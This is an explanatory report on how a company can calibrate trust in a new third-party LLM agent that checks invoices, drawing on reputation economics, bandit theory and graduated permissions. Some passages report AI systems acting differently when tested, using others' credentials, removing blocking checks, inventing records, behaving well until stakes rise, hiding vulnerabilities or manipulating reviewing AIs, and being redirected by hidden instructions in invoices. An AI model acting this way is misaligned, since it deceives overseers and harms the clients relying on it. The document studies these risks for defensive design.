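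Researchers can better judge whether a model will behave the same way in real use by suppressing its recognition that it is being tested and running the test again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Such an adjustment might also just make the model less capable, so a forum discussion under *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* proposes comparing it with random adjustments that harm performance equally. One participant notes that Anthropic didn't rerun all of its alignment tests with recognition suppressed, so even a developer with full access may not fully answer this question.

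A less demanding use of access would be to watch for warning signs as the agent works. Sun and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity as it began to respond to a harmful request, reduced it to two dimensions and drew a straight line between safe and unsafe outcomes. The line classified more than 90% of cases correctly. A company that ran N on its own machines could in principle use such a signal to stop N before it acted. But the largest Gemma model was safe in about 88% of cases, so always predicting safety would have been nearly as accurate for that model.

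Developers also search for failures that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. The auditors are AI agents with a large computing budget. According to Infobae, the auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented records without telling the user. An agent that did any of these things while processing invoices could pass an ordinary accuracy test. Outside assessors have begun to gain similar access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week arrangement in which its staff work at OpenAI and review the company's alignment tests.

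All of these audits examine a developer's model and leave out the prompt and tools that N's operator added. The company could inspect all of N only if it ran N itself or the operator agreed to give it access.

### Testing from outside

If N is a remote service, the purchasing agent sees only N's answers, and it may not find an auditor whose signed report it trusts. It can still use other agents' results to find out how well its own test predicts real work. Suppose the company has tested 40 checkers and then used them long enough to know their true success rates. On average, they scored 4 points lower at work than in the test, and the drop had a standard deviation of 5 points. If N scores 97% on 300 test invoices, the company should expect about 93% at work.

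The spread also determines how much weight to give the test. With a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance formula for the Beta distribution gives a prior strength of 0.93 × 0.07/0.0025 − 1, or about 25. The 300 test invoices therefore count for about 25 real ones, and a longer test would add almost nothing. If N got its first real invoice wrong, trust in N would fall from 0.93 to 0.89, whereas it would barely change if all 300 test invoices had been counted at full value.

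The company learned this correction only from agents that did well enough in the test to get work, and from operators who may not have known how the test worked. More data from the same source can't fix this weakness. Once operators learn which invoices the company uses, they can prepare their agents for them, and performance will drop more from test to work. The company therefore has to keep replacing its test invoices and comparing test scores with results at work.

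## How cheap identities limit the trust a newcomer can be given

A good test result doesn't show whether N's operator has cheated other clients under another name. An operator with a bad record can return as a newcomer, so no one in a market can be held to less trust than newcomers get. Raising that level helps both honest newcomers and cheats who return under new names.

### One identity after another, or many at once

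An operator that whitewashes uses one identity after another, whereas in a Sybil attack it runs many at once. John Douceur, who introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources.

Besides faking ratings, an operator can use Sybil identities to collect what a market offers each newcomer many times over. If companies give every new agent trial work worth 100 euros, an operator with 1,000 identities can take 100,000 euros' worth, so a limit on each newcomer doesn't limit the total loss.

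Submitting a fake positive rating costs very little. *AgentValve* cites a study of three blockchains by Xiong and colleagues, in which a single top rating lifted the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. The median fee for submitting one was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. More than 98% of the ratings had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

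### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) is the standard analysis of whitewashing. It models a repeated game in a large population. In each period, each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner, then some players leave for good and new ones replace them. Everyone can see how the player using each name has behaved, but any player can switch for free to a new name that nobody can link to the old one.

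Suppose two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cooperate with one another but cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A newcomer that does so for one period counts as established from then on.

An established player that cheats another gains 1, earning 2 instead of 1, but must then start again as a newcomer. In the next period it loses 1, when it would otherwise have earned at least 1. This later loss of at least 2 is enough to deter any player with a better than even chance of still being in the game by then. A newcomer has a similar reason to accept its treatment. If it cheated back, it would avoid losing 1 today but would still be a newcomer tomorrow.

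Part of the dues goes to established players and the rest is wasted. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the two earn a total of 1, instead of the 2 they would have earned by cooperating. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better if the population is large, players have finite lives and can change their names, and there is a small but persistent chance of mistakes.

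Trust in newcomers is limited mainly because the worst that can happen to a cheat is having to start again under a new name. To deter a player who would gain g by cheating, good standing must be worth at least g more than a new name. Honest newcomers have to start with the same disadvantage as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart.

Because players sometimes cheat by mistake, a community can't rely on treating newcomers well until somebody cheats and then punishing all newcomers for a while. If nobody ever made a mistake, the threat alone would keep players honest and no newcomer would suffer. But if each of 10,000 players has a 0.1% chance of cheating by mistake in any period, the chance that none of them does is about 0.005%, so newcomers would be punished almost all the time.

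Friedman and Resnick discuss two remedies. The first is an entry fee, which allows newcomers to be full members from the first day because returning under a new name costs money. But it keeps out honest players who expect to gain less than the fee. The second is a free name that can't be replaced. An issuer gives each person one name for each community, and encryption protects players' privacy by preventing the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom. Cheats can't escape their records by changing names, so newcomers no longer have to be treated as possible returning cheats. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a related remedy for online discussion, where users can easily harass others, evade bans and abandon a damaged name.

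An operator can copy one LLM agent thousands of times, so an irreplaceable name would have to belong to the operator. Identity credentials can tie N to a company, but a company is replaceable too. If N's operator can found another one for a few hundred euros, that sum is in effect the entry fee.

### What it costs to abandon a name

Suppose an established agent earns 10 in each period, while a newcomer earns 4 for five periods and 10 after that. An operator that abandons an established name for a new one loses 6 in each of five periods, or 30 in total, ignoring discounting. Fraud is therefore profitable if it brings in over 30 more than honest work. An entry fee of 20 for each new name raises that threshold to 50.

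| Newcomer's earnings in each of its first five periods | Entry fee | Cost of abandoning an established name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |

The last column also shows what it costs an honest newcomer to enter, compared with starting as an established agent. Treating newcomers better lowers this cost and the cost of abandoning a name by the same amount. If newcomers earn 10 from the start and pay no fee, abandoning a name costs nothing, and reputation deters no fraud. A market that treats newcomers as well as established agents can keep a deterrent of 30 only by charging each newcomer 30 to join.

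A fee wastes less than low earnings because somebody receives the money, whereas low earnings may reflect useful work that the newcomer was never given. But a fee can still shut out honest operators. An operator that expects only four periods of work, earning 4 in each, would not pay a fee of 20 because it would earn only 16.

The deterrent is much weaker for a new agent. If it cheats in its first period and starts again, it faces five lean periods instead of the remaining four, which costs it 6. A buyer that relied on deterrence alone could therefore trust a newcomer only where it could gain no more than 6 from fraud, or 26 with the entry fee. For an established agent, the limits are 30 and 50. Better evidence of the newcomer's honesty could justify trusting it with more.

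These figures also assume a patient operator that intends to stay in the market. If the operator values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's, the cost of abandoning an established name falls from 30 to about 22. If it plans to leave after the fraud, it loses only the honest income it would have earned by staying, which may be nothing. An entry fee doesn't deter the fraud in that case, because the operator has already paid it.

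A refundable deposit can deter fraud worth much more than the deposit costs an honest newcomer, which neither a fee nor a period of low earnings can do. An operator that forfeits a deposit of 50 for fraud loses that money whether or not it ever comes back. An honest operator gets the 50 back when it leaves, so its only cost is having the money tied up. At 1% a period, that is 10 over twenty periods. For a deposit to work, somebody must be able to establish that fraud took place and have the power to keep the money.

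### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the worked example, a fraud earns the same amount whoever commits it. In practice, buyers entrust more money to agents with better reputations, so those agents can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli) includes this effect in a model of markets for AI agents.

In the paper, a reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. These roughly correspond to the estimate and its weight in the Beta model. Together they determine the volume of business that buyers entrust to the agent. In the paper's numerical work, volume is the square root of level times maturity, so an agent with a level of 0.9 has a volume of 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1.

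In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of volume v, less whatever the agent spends on quality. Cheating takes a larger share θ of the volume. The agent then pays a fixed cost κ to re-enter and starts again from a reset state, with a low level and low maturity. If β is the value of next period's income relative to this period's, the agent cheats when

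θv − κ + β × (value of starting again) > value of continuing honestly.

Gatta and colleagues solve this exactly for the limiting case in which reputations hardly change from one period to the next. Honest work is then worth fv/(1 − β). Their illustrative values are a fee f of 0.06, a stealable share of 0.7, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a reset volume of 0.01. With β at 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6v, while cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.05 plus about 0.005 for the new start. Cheating is therefore worth more when v is above about 0.45, so only the more successful agents cheat. With β at 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2v, and no agent cheats.

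The temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation when θ exceeds f/(1 − β), meaning that an agent can steal more from each unit of business than it could ever earn from it honestly. In such a market, a buyer who relies on a long good record for protection against a large fraud may be choosing an agent with more to gain from one.

In the model, cheating becomes more attractive when buyers give newcomers more business. With β at 0.9, raising the reset volume from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the point at which cheating pays from 0.45 to 0.23. At a reset volume of 0.08, cheating pays for every agent, including newcomers. These increases in volume are small, and the limiting case assumes that a restarted agent never rebuilds its reputation. If it could, restarting would be worth more. The exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since nobody has estimated θ or β for a real market of LLM agents.

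An operator whose agent commits fraud may not need to give it a new name. If one fraud counts as one bad rating, an agent with a thousand good ratings keeps most of its standing. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally profitable in more situations when an agent can continue under its damaged name than when the market forces it to start again. A market that wants to deter fraud by established agents should therefore make a proven fraud count for much more than an ordinary failure.

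Their model also includes a stake, money that the agent locks up in proportion to its volume and loses if it cheats. Suppose the stake is 10% of volume, and tying up money costs 3% a period. In the limiting case with β at 0.9, the value of honest work falls from 0.6v to 0.57v, and the immediate gain from cheating falls from 0.7v to 0.6v. Cheating no longer pays at any volume, and an honest agent gives up 5% of its fees. But this stake is enough only because the operator also values its reputation. For an operator about to leave the market, the stake would have to be about 66% of volume.

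A larger stake is not always a better deterrent. An honest agent pays to hold the stake in every period, while a cheat loses it once. With β at 0.9, holding a stake forever at 3% a period costs 30% of its value. At more than 10% a period, holding it costs more than losing it, and a larger stake then gives agents with large volumes more temptation to cheat. In the limiting case, the larger stake still doesn't make cheating profitable for any agent that would have stayed honest with a smaller one. Stakes also make each unit of business less profitable, so honest agents spend less on quality. The paper recommends the smallest stake that deters cheating.

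### What ERC-8004 records, and how much people use it

Gatta and colleagues apply their model to ERC-8004, which has three registries. The identity registry issues the numbered tokens and records the blockchain address that controls each one. The reputation registry stores clients' feedback but has no rule for combining ratings into a score, so each marketplace calculates level and maturity in its own way. The validation registry stores attestations and proofs, which can make fraud harder or easier to detect. None of the registries ties a token to a person or firm that would suffer if the agent cheated. Tokens can also change hands, so an operator could buy one with a good record.

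Agent registrations in blockchain-based markets have grown quickly, reaching more than 550,000 identities by October 2026, according to *AgentValve*. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the total number of optional on-chain ratings at fewer than 4,000. Even if the two counts cover different periods, hardly any registered agent can have a mature reputation.

Payments are better evidence of actual use. Ramji and colleagues collected payments made between March 23 and August 26, 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. They found 66 million payments, totaling $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent, and providers received an average of about $121 each over the five months. Fear of losing that income might stop a provider from cheating on a one-cent query, but it would hardly protect a company that let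 an agent approve a 50,000-euro invoice.

### Three ways to let newcomers in

Several recent designs differ on what a newcomer should start with. *AgentValve* sells it a small amount of trust. Each agent in the network extends limited capacity to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of agents from buyer to seller has enough unused capacity. The network starts with a few agents, called TrustRoots, that the designers assume to be honest. A new provider pays a nonrefundable fee, and a TrustRoot with room in its budget extends it the same amount of capacity. If the provider's operator pays 20 euros, the provider can have up to 20 euros of unsettled sales through that TrustRoot. When a buyer reports a good result, the system adds direct capacity from that buyer to the provider, equal to the payment.

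This handles Sybil attacks well. A thousand identities that each pay 20 euros get 20,000 euros of capacity in total, the same amount they paid, and trading among themselves doesn't increase what honest agents extend to them. In the researchers' tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, honest buyers' exposure stayed within its fixed limit. An operator with no money can't enter this way, though one with a few euros can start with small sales. A rich attacker might also buy up the TrustRoots' whole budget and leave none for honest newcomers.

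The system caps what buyers can lose in payments, but the main risk for the purchasing agent's company is damage from N's work. If N charges 1 euro per invoice and a wrong check costs the company 90 euros, the cap leaves most of the loss uncovered. Processing a typical payment on Ethereum also costs 4 to 21 cents, several times the median x402 payment.

AgentRank-UC, by contrast, gives every newcomer a starting score for free. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes this system, which ranks agents by how often others use them and how well they perform. It works much like PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages. A fraction α of an agent's usage score comes from other agents' calls, and the rest comes from a baseline that the system shares out among all agents, so even an agent that nobody has ever called scores above zero. An honest operator without money is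 better off here than under the other two designs.

But each identity receives the baseline, so an operator can get more of it by registering more agents. Suppose α is 0.85, a market has 1,000 agents, and the system divides the baseline equally. Each agent is guaranteed a usage score of 0.15/1,000, or 0.00015. If one operator registers another 9,000 agents, together they are guaranteed 13.5% of all usage score without doing any work, and an honest newcomer's guaranteed score falls by a factor of ten. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a group of colluding agents can't take the whole ranking just by calling one another, but the limit they derive on what the group can take rises with its share of the baseline. Their simulated attack used a fixed group of 5 to 10 agents, so it didn't test the effect of registering more.

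They propose two defences. The baseline can favour agents with verified identities or certificates, and new identities can start with limited influence that grows over time, which is a form of dues. Both make sense, but they take back part of what the baseline gave unknown newcomers.

In Anduin, Ramji and colleagues rate a provider for a particular buyer by following payments. If a company already pays a translation service, and other customers of that service pay provider N, the company's rating of N depends on how much money flows along this chain of payments. A new provider therefore has no rating until at least one of those customers has paid it.

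To raise a rating artificially, an attacker has to create customers that spend real money at services the target buyer already uses. The researchers prove that an attacker's rating can't exceed what it spends this way, however many identities it creates. In their tests on 813 buyers, taking first place on every buyer's list cost $8,259 under the version they judged best, which was 20% of what those buyers had spent. A rating that simply counted shared customers would have cost $358 to manipulate. Individual buyers are less well protected. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but first place on its list cost only $291.

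The proof assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider. It therefore doesn't cover the case that worries Gatta and colleagues, an operator that works honestly for months and then cheats. A payment also shows only that somebody chose a provider, not that the work was good. The best version ranked a buyer's next provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. But the test included only providers that at least two buyers had paid, so it didn't cover true newcomers.

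An honest newcomer could wait a long time. N doesn't appear in a ranking until somebody has paid it, and few buyers will find it if it isn't in one. N's operator could get around this as an attacker would, by creating customers that spend money at popular services and then pay N. Reaching the top 25 for all 813 buyers would cost about $554. In effect, Anduin has an entry fee for operators willing to cheat, and the money goes to established providers.

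### Whether a deposit is evidence

A deposit can raise the purchasing agent's trust in N in two ways. Suppose 60% of new operators are honest, the rest plan a fraud worth 30, and the market requires a deposit of 50. The dishonest operators may stay away, in which case posting a deposit shows that an operator is honest. Or they may post the deposit and behave well for fear of losing it. The deposit has then changed their incentives, but the purchasing agent still can't tell which operators are honest.

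Buyers see the same good work whether the deposit kept dishonest operators out or only restrained them. The difference appears when the operator takes its deposit back or gets an opportunity worth more than 50. Trust should then stay high in the first case but fall in the second, where the chance that the operator is honest is still 60%. A company that doesn't know which happened shouldn't use the higher estimate for larger jobs.

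Posting a deposit that is too small to deter fraud can be evidence of dishonesty. Suppose the fraud is worth 200, so dishonest operators are willing to risk a deposit of 50, and whether an operator posts it depends only on having the money. If 80% of dishonest operators can raise the money but only half of honest ones can, the honest share of those who post it is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.32), or 48%, down from 60% of all operators.

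Deposits are also weaker evidence of ability than of willingness, since an operator may not know that its agent is unreliable. A deposit that covers mistakes as well as fraud is more informative, because a sensible operator would test N before risking the deposit.

All of this concerns the operator. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the agent compares future income with the gain from cheating. That describes a firm reasonably well, but N need not make this comparison. Losing the deposit doesn't change N's weights, and N may not have been told the deposit exists. If text hidden in an invoice redirects N, the operator's possible loss does nothing to stop N at that moment.

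The deposit can still affect N's conduct indirectly, because an operator with 50,000 euros at risk has a reason to choose a better model, filter hidden instructions and watch N's output. This works only for failures that the operator can foresee and prevent at a reasonable cost. The operator could also mention the deposit in N's prompt, but whether that makes N more careful can't be predicted from economic theory and would have to be tested.

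A larger deposit does not reduce failures beyond the operator's control. It can still lower the threshold for relying on N, but only if the forfeited money compensates the company. If the market destroys or keeps the deposit, the operator is punished but the company is no better off. If the company receives it, the company is protected up to the size of the deposit, regardless of what N responds to, unless other victims have claimed the money first.

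## From the first task to a track record

Tests, endorsements and deposits can all change the purchasing agent's estimate of N before N does any real work. But the company gets direct evidence only by giving N a real invoice, so the value of that first task includes what the company would learn from it.

### What a first trial is worth

In the earlier market, only 20% of newcomers are good. Good newcomers check 95% of invoices correctly, and the others check 30% correctly. The company gains 10 euros from a correct check and loses 10 from an incorrect one. N then has a 0.43 chance of getting its first invoice right, and sending it that invoice loses 1.40 euros on average, so a company that considered each invoice separately would never use N.

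Now add a second decision, whether to send N another m invoices after seeing the first result. If N got the first one right, the probability that it is good rises from 0.20 to 0.44. Its chance of getting the next one right rises to 0.59, so each further invoice is worth 1.74 euros on average. If N got the first one wrong, the probability that it is good falls below 2%, and the company stops. The whole plan is worth

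−1.40 + 0.43 × 1.74 × m = −1.40 + 0.75m.

The trial pays for itself if at least two invoices follow it. If a hundred follow, the plan is worth about 74 euros, and more if the company would also stop using N after later failures.

The trial is valuable only because its result can change what the company does next. If nobody can tell whether N's check was right, the company pays 1.40 euros for nothing. A single result may also be too weak to change the decision. If a wrong check costs 90 euros, the threshold is 0.9, and N needs four correct checks in a row to pass it. If the company ran those trials on invoices with 90 euros at stake and stopped at the first mistake, it would lose 64 euros on average. On invoices where it can lose only 10 euros, the same trials would earn it about 2 euros. If N checks small and large invoices equally well, the company should test N on the small ones.

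A purchasing agent built on a language model may not weigh the first result this way, because a failure in the first of Chen's games made some models check much more than they did with a perfect partner.

### Why the best-rated agent keeps the work

A gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates must decide how long to try each one before settling on a favourite. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. Trying a machine to learn about it is exploration, and playing the one that looks best is exploitation. A greedy strategy always exploits.

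Suppose the company rates an established checker at 0.80 and N at 0.75, but N's true success rate is 0.95. A greedy company sends every invoice to the established checker, so N's estimate stays at 0.75, just as it would if it had started below the threshold. If each success gains 10 euros and each failure loses 10, the company misses out on an average of 3 euros per invoice for as long as it keeps passing over N.

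*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the probability of such failures. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, see all earlier results, choose one of two options and leave. They start with n observations of each option, which represent the strength of their prior. If every customer is greedy and picks the option with the higher average, the probability that nobody ever picks the better one is at least a constant divided by √n, provided the options are too close for n observations to separate them clearly. Quadrupling the initial evidence therefore only halves this lower bound. Customers with Beta priors can fail in the same way, and pessimistic customers do no better than greedy ones.

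The standard remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average. One version scores an agent at its average plus √(η/n), up to a maximum of 1, where η sets the degree of optimism. Suppose η is 1, the established checker's rating rests on 400 results, and N's rating counts as 4. The established checker scores 0.80 + 0.05, or 0.85. N scores the maximum of 1, so it gets the next invoice without anyone having to believe that it is good. If N then got five of its first ten invoices wrong, its score would fall to 0.57 + 0.27, or 0.84, and the work would go back to the established checker.

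Banihashem and colleagues show that even a small share of optimistic customers removes much of the loss, because the others can see their results. Other researchers have shown, under strong assumptions, that greedy choice works well when customers' needs are varied enough. For example, a company with many Polish invoices might try N to meet its own needs and produce evidence that everyone can use.

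### Who goes first

Suppose fifty companies each have one more invoice for N after the trial, and all of them will see its result. The trial loses 1.40 euros on average, and its result is worth 0.75 euros to each company. If one company runs the trial, the fifty together gain about 36 euros, but that company ends up 0.65 euros worse off, so none of them volunteers.

A company with a hundred later invoices would profit from running the trial alone, but it would still prefer that another company run it. Economists call this free-riding. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes earlier research on agents in this position, who do explore but prefer to leave it to others. While companies wait for each other, N has no record. If N is good, the delay hurts its operator and every company that keeps using a worse checker.

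N's operator could break the deadlock by cutting its fee for the first invoice by a euro. A good operator has more reason to do this than a bad one, since its trial succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 30% for a bad operator's. A marketplace could also pay buyers to try newcomers, or recommend newcomers to some buyers without showing them the full history. Banihashem and colleagues cite research on both methods. But where identities are cheap, a subsidy for every newcomer also pays for Sybils. If companies keep their results private, nobody can free-ride, but each company must pay for its own trial.

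### Widening permissions as the record grows

The company can learn about N more safely by starting it on tasks where a mistake does little harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. In their framework, little-trusted agents work under value caps and oversight that loosen as their reputation grows. Irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or emailing a customer, call for stricter control than writing drafts. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but its permissions for high-stakes work last only for a single task. If its reputation drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions at once.

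*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) proposes four levels of autonomy. An agent first drafts actions without carrying them out, then acts with a person's approval each time, then acts alone with spot checks, and finally acts freely, subject to later audit. The proposal does not specify how results should move an agent from one level to the next, and Tomašev and colleagues give no rate either.

For N, a rate follows from the decision rule. The largest loss worth risking on an invoice is the gain multiplied by p/(1 − p). With a gain of 10 euros, a base rate of 0.8 and a prior strength of 2, this is

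maximum loss = 10 × (r + 1.6)/(s + 0.4),

where r and s are N's correct and wrong checks. N starts with a limit of 40 euros, and each correct check adds 25. After 39 correct checks the limit is 1,015 euros, and one mistake then cuts it to 290. Authority grows slowly and shrinks fast without any special penalty for failure. With a prior strength of 20, N would still start at 40 euros, but each success would add only 2.50.

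Other schemes set the penalty by hand. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system that decides whether an agent may use a tool. Every agent starts with a trust score t of 0.8. A normal outcome raises the score to t + 0.01(1 − t), and a suspicious one multiplies it by 0.7. One suspicious act lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and it then takes 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. In their sample policy for a bank, sending money requires a score of 0.8, so a new agent can do it immediately, but not after one suspicious act. Each permission to send money covers one call and expires after 30 seconds.

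These narrow permissions make a high starting score less dangerous. But the 0.8 is a setting rather than an estimate, and it is the same whether or not anyone knows which model an agent runs. The starting score also has a limited effect on how long a bad agent stays active. In tests with starting scores from 0.6 to 1.0, the system isolated an agent after two to four suspicious acts.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that promotes an agent separately for each skill. People first review all of the agent's drafts, then approve its outputs before they take effect, and finally intervene only in exceptional cases. Beyond the first stage, the agent moves up if reviewers correct few of its outputs, and fewer than they did three review periods earlier, and a person authorises the promotion. The system demotes the agent automatically when quality falls.

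Read literally, the requirement to improve would bar the best newcomers from promotion, because if N needed no corrections from the start, its correction rate could never fall. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped reading carefully, so they recommend planting known errors from time to time. Their small pilot measured output quality and did not test the promotion rule.

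### Losses that limits do not cap

Strict limits make initial trust almost unnecessary for the losses they actually cover, such as an overpayment on one small invoice or a mistake that staff catch before the money leaves. For these, the company could let any newcomer risk a few euros at a time and judge it on results.

A cap on invoice value doesn't limit N's access to data. To check even a 10-euro invoice, N may need to see the supplier's price list, and the company can't take back a list that N has leaked. *SoK* (2025) proposes scoring the risk of an action as the highest of three values: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far its effects could spread. By that measure, checking a small invoice is high-risk if N needs a confidential price list to do it. Tomašev and colleagues also list attacks in which an agent does its job correctly but hides a vulnerability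 in the result, or writes text that manipulates the AI system reviewing its work.

Small losses can also add up. If N overpays by 10 euros on each of 10,000 invoices before the next audit, the company loses 100,000 euros without a single large mistake. The company therefore needs to limit the total value of unreviewed work as well as the value of each invoice.

Limits can also be too tight. If staff recheck everything N does, N saves them no work. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) similarly warns that overly tight budgets for agents can disrupt legitimate work. To decide how tight a limit should be, the company needs an estimate of p. If p is 0.8, it can sensibly risk 40 euros on an invoice, but if p is 0.5, it can risk only 10.

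### Good conduct while stakes are low

The formula for N's limit assumes that N is as reliable on large invoices as on small ones. This assumption is the main weakness of graduated authority, because an agent can behave well while little is at stake and cheat once the company trusts it with more. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Budzyn and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which an attacker supplies a useful agent, waits for approval, and abuses the agent's permissions after later updates.

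Suppose 20% of newcomers are good, 70% are incompetent and 10% are strategic. Good and strategic agents both check 95% of small invoices correctly, but strategic agents always cheat on large ones. Incompetent agents check 30% of invoices correctly, whatever the size. The table shows the probabilities for N before and after it checks four small invoices correctly.

| Type of agent | Before | After four correct small checks |
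|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 65% |
| Incompetent | 70% | 2% |
| Strategic | 10% | 33% |

Correct checks are good evidence against incompetence. Each is 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2, times as likely from a good agent as from an incompetent one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Between good and strategic agents the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the odds stay at two to one however many small invoices N checks. N's chance of handling a large invoice correctly is 0.63 after four correct checks and would still be 0.63 after four thousand, but the formula would raise N's limit above 1,000 euros after 39 correct checks.

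This matters even if N's operator isn't planning anything. Large invoices may be harder, with more lines, several currencies and unusual terms, and an agent that does well on small ones may never have faced those difficulties.

Early tasks are informative when a strategic agent would handle them differently from a good one. The company could mix a few large forged invoices into N's first batch and have staff check N's answers before paying anything. If a strategic agent cheats on half of the forged invoices, it passes each with probability 0.475, and a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of N being good. Five correct answers would then raise the odds that N is good from 2:1 to 64:1, and N's chance of handling a large invoice correctly to about 0.94. If N can tell which invoices the company planted, the likelihood ratio returns to 1.

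Raising the limit in small steps also helps. It keeps the amount N could steal at each step below what its operator expects to earn by continuing honestly, although it doesn't reveal which type N is. A jump from 40 euros to 50,000 removes that protection.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to detect the change by keeping a separate Beta-style score for each of five aspects of an agent, including the reliability of its statements and its cooperativeness. In a simulation, an agent stayed cooperative while its reliability fell from about 90% to 30%, and the system withdrew its high-risk permission after three steps on average. But the researchers assumed a check that could detect the fall. If N stayed reliable until its first large theft, no score would drop in time to prevent it.

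### When to start again

N can change while keeping its name, so its track record may describe an earlier version of the system. In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose an inventory for banks that records each agent's model version, its tools, a digital fingerprint of its prompt and the other agents it depends on. An agent's status can change automatically when its model version changes or an agent it relies on fails, and an agent without validated status is not allowed to run. A company can use this inventory to see when to question an old record, but not to decide how much of that record to keep.

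The company can estimate how much weight to give N's old record from how much similar changes have affected other agents. Suppose N has checked 95% of invoices correctly, and the changes in other checkers' success rates when they switched models had a standard deviation of 5 points. By the variance formula for the Beta distribution, N's old rate should get a prior strength of 0.95 × 0.05/0.0025 − 1, or 18, whether N has checked a thousand invoices or a million. If minor prompt edits change success rates by only 2 points, the old rate should get a prior strength of about 118.

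After the model changes, the company can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same past invoices. Kang and colleagues distinguish whether a new model performs well from whether the agent still behaves as before. For example, both versions of N might get 95% of the invoices right while only the old one catches altered bank details. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting a coding agent if an upgrade makes its results worse in such a rerun. Budzyn and colleagues recommend fixing an agent to one version and approving updates only after checking them.

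Prompts can change by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which software supplied an agent's persona and instructions when a session began but not when it resumed. After the first turn, the agent kept its conversation history but worked without them. Fingerprinting the prompt at registration would not have revealed this, so the operator has to record what the model receives at each call.

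Restoring the old prompt may not restore the old behaviour either. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent stored memories while its self-description told it to be quick and decisive. When the experimenter restored the original, more cautious description but kept the memories, the agent did not return to its earlier behaviour. N's old record should therefore regain its full weight only if the operator restores N's memory as well.

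A new tool mostly affects what N can do with it. Permission to make payments is little evidence of how well N reads invoices, but it creates risks that N's invoice-reading record doesn't cover. A new task type calls for similar treatment. *The Agentic Company OS* attaches trust to skills, so a sales agent can assess customers freely but only write drafts when negotiating contracts. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, demotes an agent only for the category of incident in which it keeps failing.

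A change of operator leaves N's ability intact if its model, prompt and tools stay the same, but the old record no longer shows whether the person in control is honest. For a company without figures of its own, a cautious rule might be:

| What changed | How much of the old record to keep | What would justify keeping more |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The old success rate, with the weight of about 20 invoices | Matching answers from both versions on past invoices |
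| Prompt | The same, or about 100 invoices for a minor edit | The same comparison, with N's memory included |
| Tools | All of it for existing work, none for what the new tool allows | Results with the new tool |
| Operator | The record of ability if N's make-up is unchanged, none of the record of honesty | The new operator's record with other agents |
| Task type | All of it for the old task, a small capped credit for the new one | Results on the new task |

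After a change of model, prompt or operator, N's spending limit should also return to a newcomer's level until new results arrive.

The rule works only if the company learns of the change, and N's operator may not announce one. Giving older results less weight is a partial safeguard. Nipu and colleagues multiply earlier evidence by 0.985 at each step in their simulation, so a record never counts for more than about 67 outcomes. Suppose N has been correct on 95% of a thousand results, and its operator secretly switches to a model that gets only 30% right. If every result counts equally, the company's estimate of N's accuracy falls below 90% after about 84 more invoices. With the 0.985 discount, it falls below 90% after about six.
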